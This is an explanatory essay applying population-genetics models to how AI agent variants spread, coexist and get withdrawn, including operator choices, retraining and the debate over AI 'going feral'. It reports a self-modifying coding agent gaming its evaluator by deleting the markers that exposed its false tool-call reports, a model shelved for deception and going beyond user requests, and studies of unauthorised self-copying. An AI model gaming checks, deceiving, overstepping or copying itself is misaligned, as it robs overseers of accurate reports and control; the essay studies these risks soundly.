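Existing theory can handle uneven copying if copies differ only moderately in how many successors they leave. When the variance in that number is ρ², a single copy with a small advantage s fixes with a probability of about 2s/ρ² in a large population. This is Haldane's 2s divided by ρ² to account for the additional drift. With s = 0.01 and ρ² = 10, the probability is about 0.2 percent.

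The geneticists Bjarki Eldon and John Wakeley extended the Moran process so that one individual can leave many offspring in a single step. *On the eigenvalue effective size of structured populations* describes their version. In each step, one of the N individuals, chosen at random, leaves Y offspring, including itself, and Y − 1 others die to make room. In the ordinary Moran process, Y is always 2. The probability that two individuals have the same parent in the previous step is the average of Y(Y − 1), divided by N(N − 1).

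Adding up these probabilities over a generation of N steps gives 1/N_eff. If the hypothetical company replaced its 5,000 support agents one at a time, N_eff would be about 2,500. If copies of one randomly chosen agent also replaced a tenth of the fleet once per generation on average, N_eff would fall to about 96, even though nearly all copying events would still replace only one agent.

The effective size is no longer a reliable summary when a single event can move a variant's share by ten or fifty percentage points, because the sizes of those jumps then matter as well as the mean and variance of the change in share. Der, Epstein and Plotkin (2011), in *Generalized population models and the nature of genetic drift*, studied models with the same mean and variance as the Wright–Fisher model but different kinds of randomness. They found that the probability of fixation under selection could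 differ from the Wright–Fisher value by orders of magnitude.

In an extreme case, the fleet is so large that ordinary copying is hardly random, but in each generation there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the operator rebuilds the whole fleet from one randomly chosen agent. The variance of the variant's share is f(1 − f)/1,000 per generation, so N_eff is 1,000. Between rebuilds, though, a better variant grows steadily. When a rebuild comes, the variant fixes with a probability equal to its share at that time.

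The table compares this fleet with one whose drift comes from many small events. The variant starts at a share of 0.1 percent in the first two rows and at its balance share of 25 percent in the last two.

| | Many small events | Rare rebuilds of the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Fixation with a constant advantage of 1%, N_eff = 1,000 | 2% | 51% |
| Fixation with s_inv = 0.01 and η = 0.04, N_eff = 1,000 | 1.2 in 10 billion | 14% |
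| Average coexistence with the same feedback, N_eff = 1,000 | 2,500 generations | 1,000 generations |
| Average coexistence with the same feedback, N_eff = 10,000 | 3.5 trillion generations | 10,000 generations |

Negative feedback protects a minority by raising its share again after each small loss. It doesn't protect the minority from a rebuild that replaces every agent at once, so the average coexistence time is the average wait for the next rebuild. This time grows in proportion to N_eff, no longer exponentially.

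With a constant advantage, the rebuilds help the variant because they give it time to grow before chance affects its share. If the variant again starts at a share of 1/N_eff, it fixes 91 percent of the time when N_eff is 10,000 and 99 percent of the time when N_eff is 100,000. Der and colleagues found similar behaviour in some of their models, where a new mutant is certain to fix despite drift.

Some predictions depend less than others on the kind of drift. According to Der's *A Theory of Generalised Population Processes* (2010), the time a successful mutant takes to reach fixation is a stable feature of the Wright–Fisher model, while the probability of fixation depends heavily on the model. The rebuilt fleet roughly fits this pattern. With the constant advantage and an N_eff of 1,000, rebuilds multiply the probability of fixation by 25 but the average time to fixation by only about 2.4.

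In *Coalescent processes when the distribution of offspring number among individuals is highly skewed*, Eldon and Wakeley (2006) found five possible descriptions of genetic diversity in a large population, depending on how mutation and reproduction scale with population size. Only one is the standard model, and the others make drastically different predictions. In *Population Growth Combined with Wide Offspring Distributions can Increase Fixation Rate*, Alter and Louzoun report that diversity falls as the population grows in a large class of models with rare, very large reproduction events. A market for agents would similarly contain fewer lasting variants as it grew if its growth came with ever larger bulk purchases.

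Uneven copying and frequency-dependent selection can also occur together. González Casanova and Spanò model both in *Duality and fixation in Ξ-Wright–Fisher processes with frequency-dependent selection*. Each new individual has a random number of potential parents and inherits the type of the fittest one. This resembles an operator comparing several versions before choosing one.

Suppose that the variant is better than its parent, and that newcomers usually copy one agent at random but, with a small probability ε, look at three and copy the best. The variant's advantage is then s(f) = ε(2 − f), so s_inv is 2ε and η is ε. Looking at three agents instead of one nearly triples the chance of seeing a rare variant, but adds little once most agents carry it. Comparing three agents is thus enough to halve the advantage as the variant spreads, even without a shared database or food supply. It cannot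 produce coexistence, because the advantage never reaches zero.

### Copies that fail together

Copies that share weights, hardware or a cloud provider can all fail at the same time. Such failures make the advantage s vary over time, and their effect on the variant's share does not average out across copies.

*Fixation and absorption in a fluctuating environment* (Danino and Shnerb, 2017) compares two kinds of randomness. Luck that affects each individual independently changes a group of n individuals by roughly √n per generation, while a change shared by the whole group affects a number proportional to n. For a variant with a million copies, independent luck adds or removes about 1,000 copies per generation, and a shared 5 percent loss removes 50,000.

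No constant N_eff can describe both. If the variant's advantage varies from generation to generation with a standard deviation of σ, the variance of the change in its share is about σ² f²(1 − f)². Setting this equal to f(1 − f)/N_eff gives

N_eff = 1 / (σ² f(1 − f))

For σ = 20 percent, this is 100 when the variant makes up half the population and about 2,500 when it makes up 1 percent. An operator who estimated drift from two equally common versions would therefore greatly overestimate it for a rare one.

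*The Impact of Environmental Fluctuations on Evolutionary Fitness Functions* (2015) points out a related error. In its model, two types had a stable balance at 50 percent each, yet environmental fluctuations shortened the time to fixation. Someone who ignored the fluctuations could explain the short times only by assuming much stronger drift, and would infer an effective population far smaller than the real one.

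Danino and Shnerb also derived the probability that a single mutant takes over. Its advantage switches at random between s₀ + γ and s₀ − γ, and each state lasts δ generations on average. With g = γ²δ/2, the probability in a large population is approximately

p_fix = (1 − (1 + g)^(−s₀/g)) / (1 − (Ng)^(−2s₀/g))

The table applies this to a million agents. The swings are 20 percent in either direction and last five generations on average, so g = 0.1.

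| Average advantage s₀ | Fixation with a constant advantage | Fixation with shared swings |
|---|---|---|
| +1% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.4% |
| −1% | Practically zero | 0.1% |

Shared swings hardly change the probability that a better variant takes over, but they make a large difference for variants that are no better than their parent or slightly worse. With shared swings, about one in 940 variants with a 1 percent disadvantage takes over, because a long run of favourable conditions can benefit all its copies at once.

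The swings also leave a good variant vulnerable to chance loss for longer. With a constant 1 percent advantage, selection outweighs chance once a variant has about 100 copies. The variant in the table needs about 220,000 copies by Danino and Shnerb's formula for the same threshold, (exp(g/s₀) − 1)/g. A roll-out to a few hundred copies therefore gets a variant past this threshold only if those copies do not succeed and fail together.

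Rare, severe failures can also reverse which type wins. Suppose a variant gains 1 percent on its parent per generation, but in one generation out of 100 a fault in its shared model removes 90 percent of its copies. Because growth multiplies across generations, the long-run winner depends on the average *logarithm* of the growth factor relative to the parent, which here is about 0.010 − 0.023, or −1.3 percent per generation. The variant therefore almost surely declines relative to its parent, even though its average growth factor is 1.0009.

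*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses the average logarithm for this reason. In its model, the copies of an AI lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a shock can hit all of them in the same generation. Each copy either spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to humans or puts everything into making more copies. After a shock, humans restore copies, favoring those that provided the service.

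If a shock hits with probability p per generation, humans restore only the serving copies, and nothing else can restore a copy, then selection favours a lineage in which a fraction p/c of the copies serve. This fraction is 20 percent for p = 2 percent and c = 10 percent. It falls to about 10 percent if the lineage can restore its own copies at a tenth of the human capacity, because serving is then less valuable as insurance against shocks.

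All copies in this lineage inherit the same policy, which makes each serve with a certain probability. Someone who counted behaviours would see a lasting minority of 20 percent and might conclude that two variants coexist. Removing the serving copies would not remove the behaviour, because the remaining copies carry the same policy. The insurance also requires copies to act independently. Lo and Zhao show that mixing the two behaviours would no longer help the lineage if all copies made the same choice in each generation.

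### Variants that come back from storage

If an archived prompt or set of weights can be restored after its last running copy is gone, selection and drift work as before, but neither loss nor fixation is permanent. It is then more useful to ask how much of the time a variant spends at each share of the population than whether it will fix.

Let u be the probability per generation that a parent copy gives way to a restored copy of the variant, and v the probability of the reverse. Geneticists use the same terms for recurrent mutation. The fraction of time that the variant spends near a share f is, over the long run, proportional to

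exp(N_eff(2s_inv f − ηf²)) × f^(2N_eff u − 1) × (1 − f)^(2N_eff v − 1)

This is called the *stationary distribution*. *Understanding evolutionary and ecological dynamics using a continuum limit* derives it for a constant advantage, where there is no ηf² term. A version with a squared term in the exponent goes back to 1937, according to *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*. In that version, the squared term comes from genes with complete dominance.

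The exponential factor represents selection, and the two power factors represent restoration. If 2N_eff u is well below 1, the distribution peaks near zero, so the variant is usually absent. If 2N_eff u is above 1, that peak disappears because restoration usually brings a lost variant back quickly. When N = N_eff, the threshold is one restored copy every two generations, whatever the population size.

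When restoration is rare and equally likely in both directions, the ratio of the time the fleet consists only of the variant to the time it consists only of the parent is exp(N_eff(2s_inv − η)). For N_eff = 1,000 and a constant advantage of 1 percent (η = 0), this is about 485 million to 1. The variant has repeated chances to take over, while a parent copy restored into a fleet of variants almost never does. Raising η to 0.04 changes the ratio to about 1 to 485 million. The boundary is again at s_inv = η/2.

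With that feedback, the variant can still spend time as a minority. If someone restores one copy every 1,000 generations on average, about one restoration in 65 brings the variant to its balance share of 25 percent, where it stays for about 2,500 generations. It is therefore a sizeable minority roughly 4 percent of the time. If each restoration instead puts the variant on 5 percent of the fleet, about half of them reach the balance share, and the variant is present about 56 percent of the time. The stationary formula assumes that copies return one by one, so it does not exactly cover the second case.

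Plants with long-lived seeds are the closest biological comparison. A flower that has vanished from a meadow can grow back from seeds in the soil, called a *seed bank*. The seed bank also slows drift, because each year's plants come from several earlier years. But seeds die, and a type that was never common leaves few of them, whereas one intact file of saved weights can restore any number of copies after any length of time. A variant's return depends on whether someone looks for its file, so u may be zero for years and then very large for a short time.

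Some systems search their archives automatically. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system in which coding agents modify their own code, keeps earlier agents and can use them as starting points for new ones. An agent that currently has no successors may start a successful line much later. In such a system, a variant's share of the running agents is a poor predictor of whether it will have later descendants.

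An archive makes predictions harder in another way. According to Dalla Riva, one condition for applying standard evolutionary theory to families of models is that the next generation depends only on the present population. A population that draws on its archive meets this condition only if its present state is defined to include every stored version.

### When the parent learns the variant's trait

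A developer who likes a variant's behaviour can retrain the parent to behave the same way. *Distillation*, which trains one model on another's outputs, can transfer the behaviour to an unrelated model. In both cases, the behaviour spreads without any copy displacing another.

If the support agents with the look-up sentence also wrote wordier answers, both traits would spread when that variant fixed. Retraining the parent could spread only the look-up and keep the parent's shorter answers. A trait can therefore reach every agent even if the variant it first appeared in never fixes.

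The geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that separates the two ways in which a trait can become more common. Let z be 1 for an agent that has the trait and 0 for one that does not. Let n be the number of copies that the agent leaves in the next period, counting itself if it survives, and Δz the average difference in the trait between those copies and the original agent. The change in the trait's average is

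Δz̄ = Cov(n, z)/n̄ + E(n Δz)/n̄

where bars and E stand for averages over all agents. The first term is *selection*. The covariance is positive if agents with the trait leave more copies. The second term is change in *transmission*, which biologists often assume to be zero or small. It contains everything that makes a copy different from its original, including retraining, distillation and copying errors.

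Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents look up orders before answering. They leave 102 copies, while the 900 parent agents leave 900. During the same period, the operator retrains a fifth of the parent copies, or 180, to look up orders as well. At the end, 282 of the 1,002 agents look up orders, so their share has risen from 10 to 28.1 percent. Selection accounts for 0.18 percentage points of the rise and transmission for 17.96.

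An analyst who tracked only the habit would see its log odds rise by 1.26 and might conclude that the variant had a selection coefficient of 126 percent, when its actual advantage over the parent is 2 percent. Avoiding this mistake requires records of which agent each copy came from.

Retraining can also overcome negative feedback. Suppose again that the look-up has s_inv = 0.01 and η = 0.04, so that selection alone holds it at 25 percent. Because the load on the order database depends on how many agents perform the look-up, whichever version they are, f now stands for the share of agents with the habit. If the operator retrains a fraction c of the remaining parent copies in each generation, the share changes at the rate

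df/dt = (s_inv − ηf) f(1 − f) + c(1 − f)

With c = 0.01, the share of agents with the habit settles at 64 percent instead of 25 percent. With c = 0.03 or more, every agent ends up with the habit, even though agents without it would complete more tasks at that point. Negative feedback therefore keeps both kinds of agent in the population only while transmission is weak.

Transmission can also work against a trait. If each distilled successor has a 1 percent chance of losing the trait, that loss cancels a 1 percent advantage, and the trait does not spread even while it is rare. Anyone who wants a small safety improvement to last through repeated retraining therefore has to check how reliably successors inherit it.

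Whether retraining counts as inheritance depends on which unit is treated as evolving. Dalla Riva treats whole trained models and their lineages as the evolving units. On this view, training within a single run is development, like an animal growing up, and is not part of the population process that Price's equation describes. Fine-tuning, distillation and training the next model count as reproduction. The spread of training methods from one laboratory to another is *horizontal transfer*, as when bacteria pass genes to unrelated neighbours.

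This scheme suits comparing model families. For an operator who retrains a running fleet every night, counting each night as a new generation seems more useful, so that the changes appear in the transmission term. Dalla Riva's population model also assumes that a type's fitness does not depend on how common it is, which leaves out the feedback that maintains coexistence.

### When agents search for their own improvements

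The formulas describe what happens to a variant after it appears, however it arose. Biological mutations occur regardless of whether they would help, but a developer, or an agent that edits its own code, can try several changes and keep the best. This mainly changes the supply of variants, so new ones arrive sooner and are more likely to be good.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, the same two researchers' companion paper to the study of shared failures, compares adaptation by selection alone, by selection with inherited learning, and by selection with learning and search. All three versions start from the same population. In every generation, only one of two actions succeeds, and it is the same one for every individual. Those that chose the other action leave no copies.

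Each lineage inherits a probability of choosing action A. The best value equals A's chance of success, because a lineage that always chose A would die out the first time A failed. The researchers then raise that chance from 40 to 60 percent, when one individual in 10,000 has the new best value and the rest have the old one. They count the generations until the population recovers 99 percent of the growth it loses by behaving suboptimally.

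In the Darwinian version, behaviour is fixed, so the population changes only as the rare lineage spreads, which takes about 145 generations on average. In the Lamarckian version, the majority learns, closing 10 percent of its remaining gap in each generation and passing on the result. This takes about 22 generations. In the agent-directed version, the majority also tries one change per generation, which closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half, and then learns from there. This takes 6.2 generations, or 4.1 if the majority tries five changes per generation and keeps the best. Trying twenty reduces the time only to about 3.7.

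These figures rest on the generous assumptions that learning and every attempted change move in the right direction, and that an outside evaluator reliably identifies the best change. They also depend on the speed of learning. If the majority closes only 1 percent of its gap per generation, the process takes 223 generations, longer than without any learning.

Slow learning delays adaptation because it weakens selection. As the majority improves, the rare lineage loses its advantage and stops spreading. In the example with 10 percent learning, the rare lineage's log odds rise by only about 0.4 on average, which would take it from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5 in 10,000. A bound in the paper implies that it can never exceed about 1.5 percent, even by chance. The best variant stays rare while nearly the whole population comes to behave like it.

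The rare lineage's advantage depends on time and on what the parent has learned, and hardly at all on the variant's share. Weekly measurements would show the advantage shrinking, as they would under negative frequency dependence, but reducing the variant's share would not restore it. In the formulas, the constant s becomes s(t), which falls towards zero.

Search also makes a variant less likely to replace its parent before a better version appears. A variant with a 1 percent advantage needs hundreds of generations to replace its parent, while search can produce a better version every few generations.

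Faster adaptation helps only if the evaluator rewards the right behaviour. When the researchers repeat the analysis with a wrong target, the agents' scores improve just as quickly as before, and trying more changes still speeds up the improvement, but the agents settle on the wrong behaviour. As an example, the paper cites an agent descended from others in the Darwin Gödel Machine that was supposed to stop reporting tool calls it had never made. It got a perfect score by removing the markers that the evaluation used to detect these false reports.

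Selection can eventually correct the error, as long as it acts on real results and some lineage still has the right behaviour. Suppose the evaluator's target is 50 percent when the best value is 60 percent. After about six generations, the agents have almost nothing left to gain by the evaluator's measure. The correctly adapted lineage then has an advantage of about 2 percent per generation. Starting from 1 in 10,000, it takes roughly 450 generations to reach half the population.

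If the evaluator's target is 58 percent, the error does less harm in each generation, but the same correction takes about 11,000 generations. These times assume that the population is large enough that the rare lineage is not lost by chance. In a smaller population, the lineage would probably die out long before it became common, and the correct behaviour would survive only if someone had kept a copy.

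## How operators decide which variants are copied or withdrawn

An agent's operator usually decides whether to keep, restore or delete a copy of it. Animal breeders similarly choose which animals will have offspring, and geneticists treat those choices as one more source of selection. The same approach works for agents if the operator favours some copies over others without replacing a whole fleet at once.

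### An operator's preference as a growth rate

The hypothetical company duplicates its support agents in proportion to the tasks they complete. Suppose it also dislikes long answers, and copies with the look-up sentence write longer ones, so it multiplies their weight in the draw by 0.95. This lowers the variant's growth rate by about 5 percent per generation, twice what the variant gains by completing more tasks, and changes its selection coefficient from 2.5 to about −2.5 percent. Agents with the sentence are still better at their job, but their share now tends to fall.

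If c is the operator's preference, expressed as an addition to the variant's growth rate, the variant's advantage becomes

s(f) = s_inv + c − ηf

Here s_inv is the advantage that a rare variant would have if the operator had no preference between versions. The preference c changes the variant's advantage by the same amount at every share, so the earlier results hold with s_inv + c in place of s_inv. For a variant with s_inv = 0.01 and η = 0.04, a preference of +0.02 raises the balance share from 25 to 75 percent. In a population of 1,000, it also raises a single copy's probability of fixation from 1.2 in 10 billion to 5.7 percent. A preference of +0.04 gives the variant an advantage at every share, so there is no longer a balance share, while a preference of −0.02 puts it at a disadvantage at every share.

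Parent and variant can settle into a stable mixture only if s_inv + c is between 0 and η, where c is the operator's preference for the variant. A strong preference pushes the sum far outside this range. The variant then takes over if the sum is positive and it survives its first few generations, and dies out if the sum is negative. With c = 0.5, the variant grows from 5 to 95 percent of the population in about 12 generations, compared with 590 for a constant advantage of 1 percent.

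Performance still matters if the operator bases its preference on a test. Suppose the company gives each version 1,000 tasks and adopts whichever completes more. A version with a true success rate of 82 percent beats one with a rate of 80 percent about 87 percent of the time, or about 64 percent of the time if each gets only 100 tasks. Under the company's usual replacement rule, a single copy of the better version takes over only 2.4 percent of the time.

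### Rollout, quota and withdrawal

A rollout to everyone immediately takes the variant to a share of 100 percent, whatever its s_inv and η. It can therefore fix a variant that would never have taken over by itself. With s_inv = 0.01 and η = 0.04, the variant does 3 percent worse than its parent once it is everywhere. If someone restored a parent copy and the company went back to copying by performance, the parent would start to spread again.

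An operator can use a quota to keep several versions running, for example to have a fallback if the new version has a fault. If the operator resets the shares to the quota after every generation, neither drift nor selection can remove the minority. The shares then reflect only the operator's policy, even though the result looks like coexistence.

The company's corrections give some evidence of whether a variant has an advantage. Suppose a variant has a constant advantage of 1 percent and the company holds it at 10 percent of 5,000 copies. Selection then adds an average of 4.5 variant copies per generation, which the company has to remove. But drift typically adds or removes about 30 copies per generation, so the company would need about 180 generations of records to distinguish the advantage from zero.

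A looser quota works like negative feedback. If the operator's preference is c = κ(0.1 − f), it favours the variant when its share is below 10 percent and disfavours it when its share is higher, and κ adds to η. With κ = 1, a variant with a constant 1 percent advantage settles at 11 percent. With κ = 0.1, it settles at 20 percent, twice the target, because the weaker correction does not balance its advantage until it reaches that share.

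Operators can withdraw a variant however fit it is, and even a small chance of withdrawal matters a great deal for variants that spread slowly. If an operator has a 1 percent chance per generation of dropping a variant for unrelated reasons, such as cost, the variant lasts 100 generations on average. A variant that needs 590 generations to grow from 5 to 95 percent of the population then has only about a 1 in 380 chance of avoiding withdrawal during that time.

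### Two decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o, a model in its chat service ChatGPT, twice. The first time was in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers after strong protests from users, some of whom had become attached to its people-pleasing style. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of these subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as coming up with creative ideas to other models.

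OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day. Business and education customers could keep using it until 3 April in custom assistants they had built, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Software developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT.

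The figure of 0.1 percent is a poor measure of GPT-4o's fitness. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, so the percentage is lowered by including users who could not choose it. Those who could choose it had to pick it over a newer default. OpenAI decided both to withdraw the model the first time and to bring it back, and the protests worked by changing the company's preference. In the formula, users can therefore affect c as well as s_inv.

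OpenAI's business customers also make some of these decisions. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes how their workspaces moved automatically to the newest models with GPT-5.5, while each workspace could switch on selected older models for a limited time. Old and new models can therefore coexist within a workspace, but OpenAI's timetable determines for how long.

Operators can also withdraw a variant before any customer tries it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had planned to release the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain,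 said the model had shown high levels of deception. It had also gone beyond what users asked without checking back for directions.

Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that observers expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. Its strengths and faults may have been related, since a model that rarely checks back with people also needs less help from them. Customers might have adopted it quickly, but OpenAI cancelled it before they could, so its share stayed at zero.

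Sales records give a biased picture of what customers want because they cover only the versions that developers chose to release. A trait that leads developers to withhold a model will be rare in those records even if customers would have liked it.

### Domesticated or wild

Researchers disagree about whether humans will keep this much control over which AI systems are copied. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems will evolve by natural selection and acquire drives for self-preservation and dominance. The philosophers Simon Friederich and Maarten Boudry replied that humans are domesticating AI, in a paper whose abstract appears in Boudry's Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. They accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but argue that selfish systems need not win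 when people choose obedient and helpful ones. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger.

*Evolvable AI* (April 2026), by the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They think breeding AI is riskier than breeding animals because developers select for cognitive ability, which might affect their control over the systems, whereas farmers select for traits such as milk yield, which don't affect their control over the herd. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they warn that imperfect control of reproduction will most strongly favour traits that help a system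 escape that control. They therefore want complete, centralised human control over the copying of AI systems.

Boudry responded in a letter to the same journal, PNAS. The letter condenses a longer essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, in which Boudry points out that chess programs have become far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. On this view, a drive for dominance comes either from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of selection without human direction. Boudry adds that developers retrain models that behave deceptively, so deception currently lowers a model's chance of having successors.

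The chess example is weak evidence about agents because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent with access to a computer can affect things outside its task. The point about retraining is stronger, and the later shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra fits it well. But that case also supports the other side, because the unwanted behaviour had appeared in a leading company's newest model and only testing kept it from customers.

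In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that such tests may miss rare, catastrophic failures, because developers can observe what a complex system does but cannot fully inspect how it works. If a variant fails catastrophically once in 100,000 tasks, it has a 90 percent chance of completing a test of 10,000 tasks with no such failures. A fleet that handles a million tasks a day would then have about ten of them daily. The researchers also invoke the precautionary principle that uncertainty about a grave threat is no reason to delay action.

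In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that breeders never understood the genetics of their dogs either. The essay criticises the precautionary principle for ignoring what people lose when they forgo a technology such as nuclear energy. It also argues that today's models have no interests of their own, because a deployed model's future copies do not depend on whether it deceives anyone. Deception did affect the number of copies of GPT-6.1 Astra, but the decision about copying came before deployment and went against the deceptive model.

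The two sides agree on more than the exchange suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and Müller and colleagues do not say that uncontrolled evolution of AI has already begun. They disagree mostly about how near such evolution is and how much risk justifies acting now. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but argues that regulators cannot apply it without measurable thresholds. One possible measure is the fraction of new copies that no operator has approved.

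### One breeder, many breeders or none

The fixation formulas apply most directly to an ecosystem scenario in which copies arise one by one, nobody chooses among them, so c is zero, and shared resources can create feedback. The formulas can also account for human choice, because breeders' preferences can enter through c. Geneticists have long applied the same mathematics to farm animals. The formulas fail when one breeder controls everything and makes a few large decisions, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

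Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run, modify and copy them. In a passage Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues argue that this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology", because many users and competitors decide what spreads. Boudry replies that traditional crops and dog breeds also came from thousands of independent breeders. Different breeders want different things, which makes it less likely that all AI systems will evolve towards one selfish type.

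Both descriptions fit the formulas because both involve many independent choices, as the formulas require. The outcome also depends on whether breeders copy from one another. Suppose that breeders with 60 percent of all copies favor a variant by 2 percent per generation, and the others disfavor it by 3 percent. If everyone draws new copies from a common pool, the preferences cancel and the variant behaves almost like a neutral one. If each breeder copies only from its own stock, the variant can take over the first group and die out in the second, leaving it with an overall share of 60 percent. Parent and variant then coexist even though neither gains an advantage from being rare.

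No single operator can withdraw an open-weight model. If its developer ran 70 percent of all copies and shut them down, the other 30 percent would keep running. Even if every copy were shut down, the model could return without the developer's consent, whereas GPT-4o came back only because OpenAI reversed its decision to withdraw it. If 1,000 people had saved the open-weight model and each independently had a 1 percent chance per year of running it again, at least one would almost certainly do so within a year.

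There is little evidence on how far such spread has gone. OpenRouter's sales records leave out copies that people run on their own machines. Download counts are not a reliable measure either, since one download can lead to thousands of running copies or none.

Self-copying agents may have no breeder at all. Müller and colleagues' reply cites a 2025 study in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and a 2026 study of unauthorised self-copying. Simplified tests by Zhou and Freeman also suggest that agents can copy themselves. But neither side in the dispute cites a population of agents that has sustained itself outside an experiment, and Müller and colleagues say that the self-copying seen so far did not result from evolution.

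A lasting population would need to make copies faster than it lost them. If each agent makes one copy every five days on average but someone removes the agent after four, the population shrinks and dies out. A clean-up that removes parent and variant at the same rate leaves the selection coefficient between them unchanged, because subtracting one growth rate from the other cancels the loss. The variant may therefore gain share while both decline in number, so an operator trying to end an outbreak needs to track the total number of copies as well as each version's share.

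### When human help favours helpful lineages

Lo and Zhao ask whether selection could favour AI systems that help humans if humans still repaired and supplied the systems but no longer decided which to copy. In their model of shared failures, copies that serve humans benefit from human repairs. In their example with 20 percent serving copies, shocks occurred in 2 percent of generations and serving put a copy at a 10 percent disadvantage. The example assumed that humans never help the wrong copy.

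If humans restore serving and non-serving copies equally often, selection favours lineages that provide no service. This holds even if the service makes humans richer and better able to support AI, because every lineage gets that benefit but only the serving ones bear the burden of providing it. Serving gives a lineage an advantage only when human help goes specifically to the copies that serve.

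The table shows the results of Lo and Zhao's formula for the same shock rate and cost. Accuracy is the probability that humans restore a copy that serves, and also the probability that they do not restore one that does not.

| Accuracy of human help | Serving copies if AI cannot restore itself | Serving copies if AI has a tenth of human capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% |
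| 90% | 8% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% |

Service disappears entirely once AI's own repair capacity reaches about a fifth of the human capacity, no matter how accurately humans choose. A growing AI population can have the same effect without new technology if a fixed amount of human help has to cover more copies.

Rewards in normal times can affect selection much more than repairs after failures. Humans might, for example, give extra hardware or data to copies that serve. If they identify these copies with 90 percent accuracy, a reward worth 12.5 percent of a copy's ordinary resources makes up for the 10 percent it gives up by serving, and selection then favours lineages in which every copy serves. The reward has to exceed what a copy gives up because some of it goes to copies that do not serve.

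However, people may not keep choosing carefully, because checking which systems help takes effort and everyone may benefit from the service whether or not they check. In the model, people who check become less common if they get no additional benefit from checking. If they do get one, checking may spread only once enough people already do it. The same kind of threshold applies to the message format that helps an agent only when others use it.

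Service may also be present but too low to sustain human population growth. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations of a case in which a larger human population favoured more service and more service helped the population grow. The runs differed only in when the shocks came. Within ten human generations, service reached the level needed for lasting population growth in 52 percent of runs. The model's parameters are hard to estimate, and Lo and Zhao present its thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

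### After control ends

Operators can make helpful lineages common by penalising unhelpful ones. In the simplest version of Lo and Zhao's model, with perfect tests and no shocks, a helpful lineage outgrows an unhelpful one if the penalty slows growth more than helping does. Like c, the penalty falls to zero when control ends. The lineages start from the shares they had at that moment, but selection then depends on the remaining human support.

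If that support does not depend on lineage, a service that reduces copying by 5 percent puts a fully serving lineage at a disadvantage of about 5 percent per AI generation, which in this model is one cycle of training and deployment. After 50 AI generations, roughly one human generation, the ratio of fully serving to non-serving copies falls to about 8 percent of its starting value. A fully serving lineage that began with 99 percent of all copies would fall to half of all copies after about 90 AI generations.

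The decline can be much slower when human support still favours some service. In three simulated cases, control first made serving lineages common. One human generation after control ended, at least 87 percent of behaviour was still helpful on average, although the long-run levels were only 48, 20 and 38 percent. The typical run took between 12 and 45 human generations to come close to those levels. Someone who checked soon after control ended could therefore wrongly conclude that the helpful behaviour was permanent.

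Selection can act only on lineages that exist. If an operator eliminated every non-serving lineage before giving up control, service would persist until a new variant stopped serving or someone restored an old non-serving one from storage. If a few non-serving copies survived and spread, a later improvement in human support could reverse their spread, but the serving lineages would first have to recover the share they had lost.
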